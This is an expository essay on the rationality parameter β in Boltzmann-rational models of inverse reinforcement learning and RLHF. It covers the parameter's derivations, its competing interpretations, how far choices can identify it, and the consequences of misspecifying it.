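# Rationality parameters in inverse reinforcement learning as measures of human preference consistency

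## How a noisy-choice model infers preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives outcomes numerical scores, and a program learns by trial and error to act so that the score is high. In IRL, the researcher starts with a record of someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the person appears to pursue. Arora and Doshi (2018) survey these methods, which spare the programmer from specifying the reward function by hand.

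Specifying a reward function by hand is hard. A driver trades time against safety, stress and fuel, but few drivers could state how much of one they would give up for another. An automated car given the wrong trade-offs would drive competently, but in a way nobody wanted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same problem in terms of AI safety, where a system must align its values with people's to help them without posing unwarranted risks, but is not given those values at the start.

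People's behaviour reflects what they want only imperfectly. Bıyık (2022) gives some of the reasons in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on teaching robots. A robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by remote control, people have cognitive limits, and their habits and biases make their demonstrations differ from what they would like the robot to do. Anyone who infers goals from behaviour therefore also needs an account of how behaviour departs from those goals.

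The usual theory is that people pick better options more often than worse ones, with some noise, and that a single number, the rationality parameter (β), sets the amount of noise. A β fitted to someone's choices may also indicate how rational, reliable or consistent that person is, but whether it does depends partly on how the inference uses it.

### A choice between two options

Suppose a person chooses between A and B, which have rewards r(A) and r(B) for that person. In the Boltzmann-rational model, also known as the noisy-rational model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its reward). For two options this gives

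P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β·Δr)]

where Δr = r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to both options changes nothing. And because β multiplies the gap, mistakes are common between options of nearly equal worth and rare between options that are far apart. A diner with a middling β will sometimes order the second-best soup but will hardly ever order a dish that she detests.

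With the gap fixed at 1, the probability that the person picks the better option rises with β. It is 50% at β = 0, 62% at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and 99.3% at β = 5, and it never reaches 100% at any finite β.

Some authors use the temperature, 1/β, so that a high temperature means noisy choice, but Bıyık calls β itself a temperature. Neither usage refers to the sampling temperature of a language model, which controls how varied the model's output is.

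### Reasoning back from choices to rewards

The formula gives the probability of each choice for a given reward function. To infer the reward function from observed choices, the learner (the program doing the inference) uses Bayes' rule. It starts with a belief about the reward function and shifts it towards the hypotheses that make those choices more probable.

Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses equally likely, that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1. A person then faces the same choice between A and B ten times and picks A seven times. Each pick of A has probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)) if A is better and 1/(1 + exp(β)) if B is better. The ratio of these probabilities is exp(β), so each pick of A multiplies the odds that A is better by exp(β), and each pick of B divides them by exp(β). After seven picks of A and three of B, the odds that A is better are exp(4β).

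| Assumed β | Chance of picking the better option | Odds that A is better, after 7 of 10 | Belief that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 7.4 | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | 55 | 98% |
| 2 | 88% | about 3,000 | 99.97% |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 485 million | practically 100% |

Every row uses the same ten choices but a different β, which the researcher picked to set how reliable the learner assumes the person to be. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which calls this parameter α, likewise describes it as the "degree of confidence" that the observer has in the expert's ability to choose well.

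Because β and the size of the gap are fixed in advance, the odds in this example depend only on the number of As minus the number of Bs. A person who picks A four times out of four therefore leaves the learner with the same belief as a person who picks A 52 times out of 100, although most onlookers would call the first decided and the second nearly indifferent.

The bottom row is also odd. If A really is better by 1 and β really is 5, a person will pick B exactly three times out of ten in only about one of every 29,000 such series. The data practically refute this assumption, yet the learner is most certain under it, so a β that is too high does not show up as uncertainty in the learner's conclusions.

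In this example, the learner could instead estimate β from the ten choices. Seven picks in ten fit best at β ≈ 0.85, but only because both hypotheses set the size of the reward gap at 1. If the size of the gap is also unknown, the learner can estimate only the product β·Δr from the choices.

The multiplication also assumes that the ten choices are separate pieces of evidence. Bıyık explicitly assumes, for both demonstrations and answers to questions, that each response depends only on the reward function and the current query. Ramachandran and Amir likewise assume that the expert's way of acting does not change with what the expert did or saw before. Someone who chose A once for a reason, and then six more times because she had chosen it the time before, violates this assumption, but the multiplication still counts all seven choices as separate evidence for A.

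### Demonstrations made of many actions

Often the evidence is a whole course of action, such as a drive across town or a robot arm's path to a cup. The simplest extension treats the complete path as one big choice among all the paths that the person could have taken:

P(path) = exp(β·R(path)) / Σ exp(β·R(path′))

Here R(path) is the sum of the rewards along the path, and the sum in the denominator runs over every possible path′. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses this form without a separate β. This is equivalent to setting β to 1, so the scale of the rewards determines how noisy the choices are.

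Ramachandran and Amir had applied the exponential to each action separately. In their version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α·Q*), where Q* is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and then acting perfectly from then on. The probability of a demonstration is the product of its actions' probabilities.

A noisy-choice model can treat a person as choosing among whole paths or as choosing one action at a time, and the two versions can assign different probabilities to the same route. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. If the traveller chooses among whole paths, each route has a probability of one third. If she chooses action by action, she first faces a fork with two equally good branches, so the separate route gets 50% and the two that share a branch get 25% each.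 The action-by-action probabilities change on the return journey, where the forks come in a different order. A β fitted under one version therefore cannot be used in the other, even for the same person on the same roads.

Ziebart and colleagues also compared the two versions on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the remaining 7,403. The most likely route under the whole-path model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a rule that predicts the fastest route. Modelling drivers' preferences therefore improved predictions much more than choosing one noise model over the other did.

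A learner can also combine kinds of evidence. Bıyık gets a rough estimate of the reward function from a few demonstrations, then refines it by asking the person to pick the best of several recorded robot movements. He uses a separate β for each kind of evidence, which seems sensible because steering a robot arm is much harder than choosing between recordings. As a result, one person with one set of preferences has two rationality parameters.

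### Where the formula came from

The idea that comparisons are noisy readings of an underlying scale is about a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered an observer who compares handwriting specimens for excellence. Each specimen produces a reaction in the observer, which Thurstone called a "discriminal process". This reaction varies from one occasion to the next, so the observer will sometimes prefer the specimen that strikes her as worse on average.

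His companion paper *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes a case with three specimens that anticipates much of the later trouble with β. One neighbouring pair is only two thirds as far apart as the other, but the observer picks the better specimen 71% of the time in both pairs because her reactions to the more widely spaced pair are more scattered. How often people notice a difference depends on its size relative to the noise, so the frequency alone is not enough to separate size from noise.

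Thurstone's noise followed a bell curve. If it follows a slightly lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the exponential formula exactly, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain. The two-option version is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength and set the probability that one item beats another at its share of their combined strength; writing each strength as exp(β × reward) turns this into the Boltzmann formula. In a later review, Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, named food technology, marketing research and sport as the main fields of application. Duncan Luce, in 1959, came to the formula from an axiom: the odds between two options should stay the same whatever else is on the menu. (The formula has several other derivations,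 as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) sets out.)

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the machine learning problem of finding a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal and contains no noise. Their main worry was "degeneracy", which means that a large set of reward functions makes any given behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because every action is then equally good. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by the widest margin.

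In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir dropped the requirement that the expert be infallible. Their method assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of searching for a single answer. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method is the special case in which the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known, the prior takes a particular form and the learner reports only the most probable reward function. Ziebart and colleagues introduced their whole-path model in 2008, but it needed an approximation when actions have random outcomes. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles randomness differently. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

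### The same formula in RLHF

The formula is now most familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots and other AI systems on people's judgements. The system produces pairs of outputs, such as two answers to the same question or two clips of a simulated robot, and a person, the annotator, says which is better. A second program, the reward model, gives each output a score, and developers adjust it to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the two-option formula. They then use ordinary reinforcement learning to train the system to produce outputs that score highly, and can repeat the cycle with new outputs. Unlike in classical IRL, the person judges behaviour and does not have to demonstrate it.

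Most of this work leaves β out of the formula, which Kaufmann and colleagues point out amounts to assuming a β of 1 for everybody. They also describe an influential 2017 RLHF paper in which Paul Christiano and others assumed that annotators follow the formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. Under that assumption, annotators still get one comparison in twenty wrong when the gap in reward between the outputs is very large, whereas under the formula alone the error rate approaches zero.

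Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model, also uses the symbol β, but for a different quantity. DPO's β controls how closely the trained model stays to the model it started from. Developers choose its value to suit their training run, so it does not measure how noisy or rational the annotators were.

### Four things that "consistent preferences" can mean

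Preference consistency can mean at least four things, and whether β measures it depends on which one is meant.

- Repeat agreement is the chance that a person gives the same answer when the same question comes up twice. Anna chooses tea over coffee on Monday and again on Friday.
- Coherence is the property of a set of choices that some single preference ordering could produce them all. Anna takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and tea over juice.
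- Frame invariance means giving the same answer to the same question when only its wording or presentation changes. Anna agrees to an operation whether the surgeon speaks of a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.
- Fidelity is agreement between a person's choices and the preferences that the person would hold without some interfering influence. Anna buys the phone contract that she would also have bought from a salesman who did not hide the cheaper one.

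The preferences a person would have without interference are the hardest kind to define, because people dispute which influences count as interference and what someone would want without them. But most users of IRL want to infer these preferences, because they want to serve the person rather than whoever is trying to sell that person something.

A person can have one of the four without another. Ben always takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. His repeat agreement is perfect, but his choices are incoherent because no ordering of the three drinks could produce them. If a researcher collects equal numbers of each comparison and fits the Boltzmann model, the best fit gives all three drinks the same reward. The fitted model therefore predicts that Ben is equally likely to pick either drink in any pair, even though he always picks the same one. Carla's choices are coherent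 within each day, but she repeats none of them from one day to the next. On Monday they all fit the order tea, coffee, juice, and on Tuesday they all fit the order juice, coffee, tea.

David agrees to an operation every time he hears the survival rate and refuses every time he hears the death rate. Kaufmann and colleagues list framing effects like this among the known hazards of asking people for their preferences. If a researcher uses only one wording, David will choose consistently and appear to have a very high β, but his choices will look like noise if the researcher uses each wording half the time and doesn't record which one he heard.

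The first three kinds together don't guarantee the fourth either. A commuter may take the same road every morning, rank all the alternatives below it and keep to that ranking however the question is worded, only because a navigation company made a better road hard to find in its app. Bıyık mentions a less contrived example, research by Basu and colleagues on automated cars, which suggests that people want such a car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. However consistent their own driving may be, it is a poor guide to what they want from the car.

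Fidelity without repeat agreement is also possible, and common. Someone who hardly cares which of two brands of rice she buys will sometimes buy one and sometimes the other, without any influence leading her astray. If she picks the better option with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At β = 1, that is 61% for a gap of 1 and 50.1% for a gap of 0.1, so the same shopper with the same rationality parameter looks fairly steady on one question and almost random on another.

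## What the rationality parameter is said to measure

The exponential formula follows from several accounts of how people choose, and each gives β a different meaning. Two researchers can fit the same β to the same shopper, and one may take it to measure how much she loses by choosing badly while the other takes it to measure the part of her tastes that neither of them can observe. The accounts also imply different predictions about what a person with a low β will do when she faces the same choice again.

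### The size of a person's errors

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, wanted one model for all the ways people reveal their wishes to a robot, such as demonstrating a task, comparing two movements, pushing the robot away or switching it off. They treat each of these as a noisy choice from a set of options. They justify the noise with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for something good enough instead of searching for the best.

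Suppose the best option on a menu has reward r_max and the person's average reward falls short of it by ε. Many patterns of choice have that average. Jeon and colleagues pick the pattern with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, because any other would build in an assumption about the person that the shortfall alone does not support. They therefore maximise

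H(P) = −Σ P(c)·log P(c)

subject to Σ P(c)·r(c) = r_max − ε and to the probabilities adding up to 1. Attaching a multiplier β to the first constraint and λ to the second, and setting the derivative for each option to zero, gives

−log P(c) − 1 + β·r(c) + λ = 0

so log P(c) equals β·r(c) plus a constant, and P(c) is proportional to exp(β·r(c)). The average reward rises with β, so each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a lower β.

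| Type of person | Average shortfall ε | β |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | approaches 0 | approaches +∞ |
| Random | best reward minus the plain average of the menu | 0 |
| Anti-rational (always picks the worst) | approaches best reward minus worst | approaches −∞ |

The arithmetic supports reading β as a measure of how far a person's choices fall short of the highest available reward. If the researcher knows the rewards, the β that best fits a record of choices is the one at which the model's average reward equals the average the person actually got, so the fitted β expresses the shortfall on a different scale.

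The β that corresponds to a given average loss depends on the options available. Someone who loses 0.1 units of reward per choice on average has a β of 2.2 when choosing between two options whose rewards differ by 1, but a β of 0.46 when they differ by 10. A person who applies the same standard of "good enough" to every choice will therefore have a β that varies with the options.

The average shortfall also doesn't measure whether people choose consistently. Suppose a diner always orders the middle of three dishes worth 2, 1 and 0 to her. Her average shortfall is 1, the same as if she ordered at random, so her β is 0 even though anyone who knows her could predict her next order. She is a satisficer in Simon's sense, but the maximum-entropy step, which represents the modeller's ignorance about how she falls short, wrongly models her orders as random. The shortfall determines her order only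 when it is close to zero, because she must then almost always choose the best dish.

The errors may also come from clumsiness rather than poor judgement. Jeon and colleagues give a person one β for deciding which kind of feedback to offer and another for carrying out that decision, where clumsiness may be the source of the noise.

### The spread of what the researcher cannot see

Economists usually derive the formula from a random utility model. They assume that the person always picks the option with the highest utility, but that the researcher sees only part of that utility. The utility of option k is U(k) = r(k) + e(k), where r(k) is the part in the researcher's model and e(k) is everything else, which the researcher treats as a random shock. They also assume that the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution with scale s, so the probability of a shock below x is exp(−exp(−x/s)).

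If the shock to option k happens to be x, then k wins as long as every other shock e(j) stays below x + r(k) − r(j). The chance that k wins is the product of those probabilities, averaged over all values of x:

P(k) = ∫ f(x) · Π exp(−exp(−(x + r(k) − r(j))/s)) dx

Here the product runs over the other options and f(x) = (1/s)·exp(−x/s)·exp(−exp(−x/s)) is the density of the Gumbel distribution. Substituting t = exp(−x/s) reduces the integral to ∫ exp(−t·S) dt from zero to infinity, where S is the sum of exp((r(j) − r(k))/s) over all options, k included. That integral equals 1/S, so

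P(k) = exp(r(k)/s) / Σ exp(r(j)/s)

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/s. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) credits the result to the economist Daniel McFadden, who published it in 1974. The standard deviation of a Gumbel shock is about 1.28 times its scale, so at β = 1 the typical shock is somewhat larger than a reward gap of 1. (Notation is a trap here: *On the representation of the nested logit model* (2019) uses β for the scale itself, so a large β there means a lot of noise.)

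The Gumbel curve is favored mainly for convenience. A bell curve is at least as natural, but as *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) points out, it does not lead to a formula in simple functions. The Gumbel distribution arises as the limit for the largest of many independent random quantities, a role that *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) compares to the bell curve's role for averages. But there is no obvious reason to treat a person's unobserved tastes as the largest of many such quantities.

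On this account, a low β means that choices look random relative to what the researcher has observed. A swimmer might drive past the nearest lake every Saturday to reach the one where her sister lives. If the model contains only distance and water quality, her β will be low. If the researcher adds the sister's address, β goes up even though nothing about the swimmer has changed.

What β implies about consistency then depends on whether the shocks persist from one choice to the next. If they are lasting tastes like the swimmer's, she repeats her choices and they fit a single ordering whatever her β is. If each choice brings new shocks, as Thurstone supposed for his observers, β affects both how often she repeats a choice and how often her choices fit a single ordering. In that case, with three options worth 2, 1 and 0 and a single answer for each pair, the chance that the three answers form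 a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) is 25% at β = 0, 13% at β = 1 and 3% at β = 2.

Bierlaire's *Choice with multiple alternatives* lists the usual statistical assumptions of the logit model, as economists call the formula. The model assumes that the shocks are independent across options and individuals, and that they have the same scale for everyone. The last assumption gives everyone the same β, so a researcher who adopts it cannot use β to compare how rational different people are.

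### The effort of leaving a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, argue that a good theory of choice must account for the cost of deliberation. Their example is an antelope that would get eaten if it compared every escape route before running from a predator. They assume that the cost of bringing about an outcome depends only on its probability, that less probable outcomes cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply, and only a logarithm turns products into sums, the cost must be −(1/β)·log p.

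A person in this theory starts with default probabilities p₀(x), which may come from habit, and moves to new probabilities p(x) after weighing the rewards U(x). The person's choices maximise

Σ p(x)·U(x) − (1/β)·Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/p₀(x))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the amount of information it takes to move from the default to the new probabilities. β is the exchange rate between them, since each unit of information costs 1/β units of reward. The solution is

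p(x) = p₀(x)·exp(β·U(x)) / Σ p₀(x′)·exp(β·U(x′))

If the default gives every option the same probability, this is the ordinary Boltzmann formula. Otherwise, a person with a β of 0 follows the default instead of choosing uniformly at random, which can make a large difference. For example, a commuter whose default is to take the old road 90% of the time would still do so at a β of 0, even though a new road is better by 1.

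| β | Takes the better road | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 82% |
| 1 | 23% | 64% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |

Agreement between repeated choices falls as the commuter begins to think about her route and rises again only once thinking mostly outweighs her default. At β = 1, she takes the old road on 77% of trips. A researcher who overlooks the default and assumes β = 1 will wrongly conclude that the old road is better by 1.2. If the researcher instead knows that the new road is better by 1 and estimates β, the estimate will be −1.2, and the researcher will call the commuter anti-rational.

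An old objection to theories of this kind is that finding the best trade-off between reward and effort is harder than finding the best option, so a person with limited resources could hardly do it. Ortega and Braun reply that the person need not reason about the limits. She searches at random until her resources run out, and the formula is an observer's description of the result. They illustrate this with someone who draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. Drawing more balls has much the same effect as raising β, and each extra draw adds less. In one of their examples, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws.

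The difference between the two descriptions provably shrinks exponentially as β and the number of draws grow together. In that limit, however, both descriptions put all their weight on the best option. For small values, the proven bound can exceed 1, and then it rules out nothing. The theorem is therefore weakest for the hurried or distracted people the theory is supposed to describe.

If β measures effort, it should rise when people have more time or more at stake. Experimenters can check this by varying thinking time. β should also depend on the situation as much as on the person. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that changing the available options may change both the default and β.

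Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, apply the idea to medical decisions, with a default such as a clinical guideline. They call the counterpart of β "flexibility". A doctor with low flexibility sticks to the guideline, so a low score does not indicate erratic behaviour. They offer the parameter as an "as-if" description of the doctor's behaviour and make no claim about the doctor's mental processes.

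### Confidence in the observer's model

Some roboticists now treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains a person's behavior, rather than as a fact about the person. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) apply this reading to a small quadcopter that has to cross a room without hitting someone walking there. The robot's model predicts that the walker will head straight for a known goal, and it scores each step by the total distance she would walk if she took that step and then went directly to the goal.

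The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β and revises them whenever the walker takes a step u from position x:

new b(β) = P(u | x; β)·b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′)·b(β′)

Suppose, to simplify, that the quadcopter considers only β = 0 and β = 5, initially gives them equal probability, and sees only two kinds of step: direct ones, and sidesteps that are worse by 1. After five direct steps, it gives β = 5 a probability of 97%. A single sidestep then cuts this to 29%, because a sidestep has a probability of 50% at β = 0 and less than 1% at β = 5. The quadcopter now predicts that the walker could go almost anywhere and gives her more room. Between steps, Fisac and colleagues also let the probabilities of the β values drift back towards equality, so that old observations gradually count for less.

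They recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed the recordings while a simulated quadcopter flew across the same room. They compared the updated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

- When the robot knew the walker's goal and nothing was in the way, the three methods did about equally well.
- When the walkers had to go round a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the robot with the updated β kept a greater distance from them and also arrived sooner.
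- When the walkers visited two known goals and then headed for one that the robot didn't know about, all three methods kept similar distances, but the updated β saved several seconds.

The walkers were recordings, so they could not react to the quadcopter. The two fixed values also lie at opposite extremes, so the comparison doesn't show how well a moderate fixed β would have done. Still, the coffee spill illustrates the conceptual point. People who walk round it are behaving sensibly and would do so every time, but their β drops because the robot can't see the spill.

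*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), by Bobu and colleagues, extends the idea from predicting people to learning what they want. People demonstrated household movements on a robot arm with seven joints. In one case they steered the arm away from a laptop, which the robot's hypotheses accounted for, and in another away from the user's body, which the hypotheses left out. In the second case, the method is meant to estimate a low β and assign roughly equal belief to all its hypotheses, so that the robot does not confidently learn the wrong preference.

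The shift in meaning persisted after the original experiments. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) defines β as confidence in the predictive model, while noting that cognitive scientists introduced it to represent a person's rationality.

### An axiom about menus

Luce derived the formula without assuming anything about errors, shocks or effort. Under his axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a diner who orders soup twice as often as salad must still do so after the restaurant adds pie to the menu, however popular the pie is.

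*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*) uses a slightly stronger version, in which the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their values. Let ψ(d) be the odds in favour of an option that is better by d. Suppose A is better than B by d₁, and B is better than C by d₂. The odds of A against B times the odds of B against C must equal the odds of A against C, so ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). If better options also have higher probabilities, the only solutions are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(β·d) with β above 0. On this reading, β measures how sensitive a person is to value, and an extra point of reward for an option multiplies its odds against any other by exp(β), whatever other options are available.

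The argument needs at least three options. With two, there is only one ratio and nothing to constrain it, so many other increasing curves also satisfy the axiom. Pitis points out that RLHF usually compares two options, so the axiom cannot justify the formula there.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection to the axiom in 1960, and it is now best known in a version about buses. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus the other half. The company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for colour. She doesn't care about colour, so the two buses must be equally likely, and the axiom requires the car to remain as likely as the red bus. Each option therefore gets a third, so the car's share falls from a half to a third because of a bus that differs only in colour. Pitis gives a version in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten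 of which are paraphrases of one another. The paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability, and the only real alternative gets 9%.

The objection seems to me decisive against the axiom as a general law of human choice, and economists had reached similar conclusions long before. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic" in many situations and proposed a model in which similar options can share their shocks. Another repair, the nested logit, sorts similar options into groups and uses one β inside each group and a second parameter for the choice between groups. If the second parameter is half of β, the share of the ten paraphrases falls from 91% to 76%. In robotics, *LESS is More* (2020) treats movements with identical features as a single option and gives less weight to movements that resemble many others.

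Pitis defends Luce's axiom as a rule for designing artificial agents, and only where the options are genuinely distinct. The axiom is practical for design because an engineer can add or remove actions without changing the agent's relative preferences among the rest. Luce wanted to describe people, and it is an empirical question whether their odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when the other available options change. Even if those odds do stay the same, the axiom does not determine the value of β.

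### What each reading implies about consistency

A good fit cannot show which reading is correct. As Pitis recounts, John Yellott showed in 1977 that, with three or more options and independent shocks from a common distribution, Luce's axiom holds exactly when the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the two readings predict the same choice probabilities on every menu. McFadden had already warned in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that researchers can use, or misuse, the logit formula without any theory of choice.

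If β is so high that a person practically always chooses the option with the highest reward, and the rewards stay the same, then their choices will be coherent and will practically always repeat when the same options are offered again, whatever β is taken to measure. At ordinary values, what a higher β implies depends on what it measures.

| What β measures | Repeat agreement | Coherence | Frame invariance | Fidelity |
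|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of errors | No | No | No | Yes, if the rewards match what the person would want without interference |
| Spread of unseen utility | Only if each choice brings new shocks | Only if each choice brings new shocks | No | Only if the shocks are mistakes and not tastes |
| Limited effort | Only if the default favours no option | Only if the default favours no option | Partly, where wording acts by shifting the default | Partly, where the influence acts by shifting the default |
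| Confidence in the model | No | No | No | No |
| Sensitivity to value under Luce's axiom | Yes, if successive choices are independent | Yes, if successive choices are independent | No | No |

Every method in the table for measuring fidelity requires the researcher to learn the rewards from something other than the choices being studied. Otherwise the inferred rewards can include the effect of whatever interfered with those choices. The commuter whose navigation app hid the better road will then seem to strongly prefer the worse one, and her β will be high.

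## What choices can and cannot reveal about the parameter

A woman chooses between two cafés on 100 mornings and goes to the first one 80 times. In the Boltzmann model, the odds of that choice are exp(β·Δr), where β is the rationality parameter and Δr is the difference in reward between the cafés. Her odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so β·Δr is about 1.39. She could equally be a careful person with a weak preference (β = 2.77, Δr = 0.5) or a careless person with a strong one (β = 0.35, Δr = 4).

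Asking her again doesn't distinguish the two cases, because two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% in both. Observing her choices on another thousand mornings would make the estimate of 1.39 more precise, but it wouldn't separate the rationality parameter from the reward difference.

### What the record does pin down

Choices still reveal a good deal about ratios. If the woman prefers the first café to a third one 94% of the time, the product for that pair is 2.77, so the gap is twice as large as the one between the first and second cafés, provided that her β is the same for both pairs. If she picks the first café over the second only 67% of the time when she is tired, the product has fallen to 0.69. Either her β has halved or she cares half as much about cafés. The researcher can learn how one factor changed only by assuming that the other stayed the same.

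Comparing two people requires the stronger assumption that both care equally about the options. A researcher who sets everyone's reward gap to 1 and ranks people by their fitted β is actually ranking them by β·Δr. Coffee lovers will then appear more rational than people who care little about what they drink.

The same ambiguity arises in games. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies two players with directly opposed interests who respond to each other with Boltzmann noise. Comparable earlier methods for inferring what such players want needed to know the temperature in advance. Multiplying the payoffs and the temperature by the same number leaves the players' behaviour unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know the temperature cannot tell a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from an erratic player in a high-stakes one.

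Watching people in more settings doesn't solve the problem, because the same rescaling works in every setting. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), a program chooses the environments in which a simulated expert demonstrates a task. It learned an equally useful reward function from as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations that rival methods needed, but the method takes the expert's temperature as given. If that temperature is wrong, the paper's guarantees still hold, but with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

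The program often requested demonstrations in mazes where walls blocked every goal. When these mazes left the expert room to move, the expert wandered at random because every place within reach had the same reward. Since the temperature was known, this wandering was useful evidence of those equal rewards. Without knowing the temperature, a researcher could not have told the expert from someone with a β of 0, who chooses at random whatever the rewards are.

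### How much harm a wrong β does

Choices alone cannot determine β, so many researchers pick a value for it. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out what a learner can still infer correctly when its model of the person is wrong. They give the learner unlimited data on the person's policy, meaning the probability that she takes each action in each situation. They ask whether the inferred reward function ranks all possible policies in the same order as her true reward function.

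A proof for the Boltzmann model shows that the learner still gets the ranking right if its only mistake is the value of β, but that this is not guaranteed for any other kind of mistake. The person's action probabilities depend on β·Q*, the product of β and the total reward she can expect after each action. A learner that assumes twice her real β therefore infers differences in Q* that are half as large as the real ones, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

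The second half rests on a description of all the changes to a reward function that preserve the ranking. There are only three ingredients, which can be combined freely:

- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number;
- potential shaping, which pays an advance for reaching a promising situation and takes it back later;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same.

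A mistaken β causes changes of just this kind. Any other mistake can, for some reward functions, cause a change outside the list.

The theorem offers reassurance when a learner assumes the wrong value for a single, constant β, but it doesn't cover a person whose β varies from one kind of decision to another. Suppose two job offers differ in value to someone by 2 and two breakfasts by 1, but she reads contracts so inattentively that her β is 0.5 for jobs and 3 for breakfasts. A learner that assumes a β of 1 for both infers gaps of 1 and 3. It correctly identifies which job and which breakfast she prefers. But if it can secure only one of them for her, it will choose the breakfast, although she would gain twice as much from the job.

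A correct ranking of policies also doesn't determine how much better one is than another, which matters when a system serves several people. Suppose a program sets the office thermostat by adding up two colleagues' inferred rewards. If it assumes too low a β for one of them, it will overstate how much she cares and give her preferences too much weight.

Skalse and Abate also considered an easier goal, finding the policy that is best for the person without ranking the others. Here the Boltzmann model tolerates any chooser who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The inattentive job-seeker passes this test. The commuter whose default keeps her on the worse road most mornings fails it. (A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no margin at all: it tolerates no misspecification, even for the easier goal.)

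| The learner's mistake | Best policy still right? | Ranking of policies still right? |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong β for everything | Yes | Yes |
| β differs between situations | Yes | Not in general |
| Other noise, with the best action still the most frequent | Yes | Not in general |
| A worse action is the most frequent | Not in general | Not in general |
| Wrong discount rate | Not in general | Not in general |
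| Wrong idea of where actions lead | Not in general | Not in general |

Researchers often choose the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, casually, but a wrong rate can lead a learner to infer the wrong rewards. Suppose someone can have tea today, worth 1 to her, or cake tomorrow, worth 3 when she gets it, and a day's delay halves the value of anything for her. The cake is then worth 1.5 today, so she prefers it by 0.5. A learner that knows her β and the value of the tea, but assumes that a day's delay reduces value by only 10%, will infer from her choices that the cake is worth 1.67, since 0.9 × 1.67 = 1.5. At her actual discount rate, a cake worth 1.67 tomorrow is worth only 0.83 today, so she should choose the tea.

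In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in the discount rate would have small effects, but left the question open. The follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), replaced the all-or-nothing comparison of reward functions with a measure of distance between them. Even by this measure, for a very wide class of models, no error in the discount rate is small enough to guarantee that the inferred reward function is close to the true one. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a typical small error does much damage.

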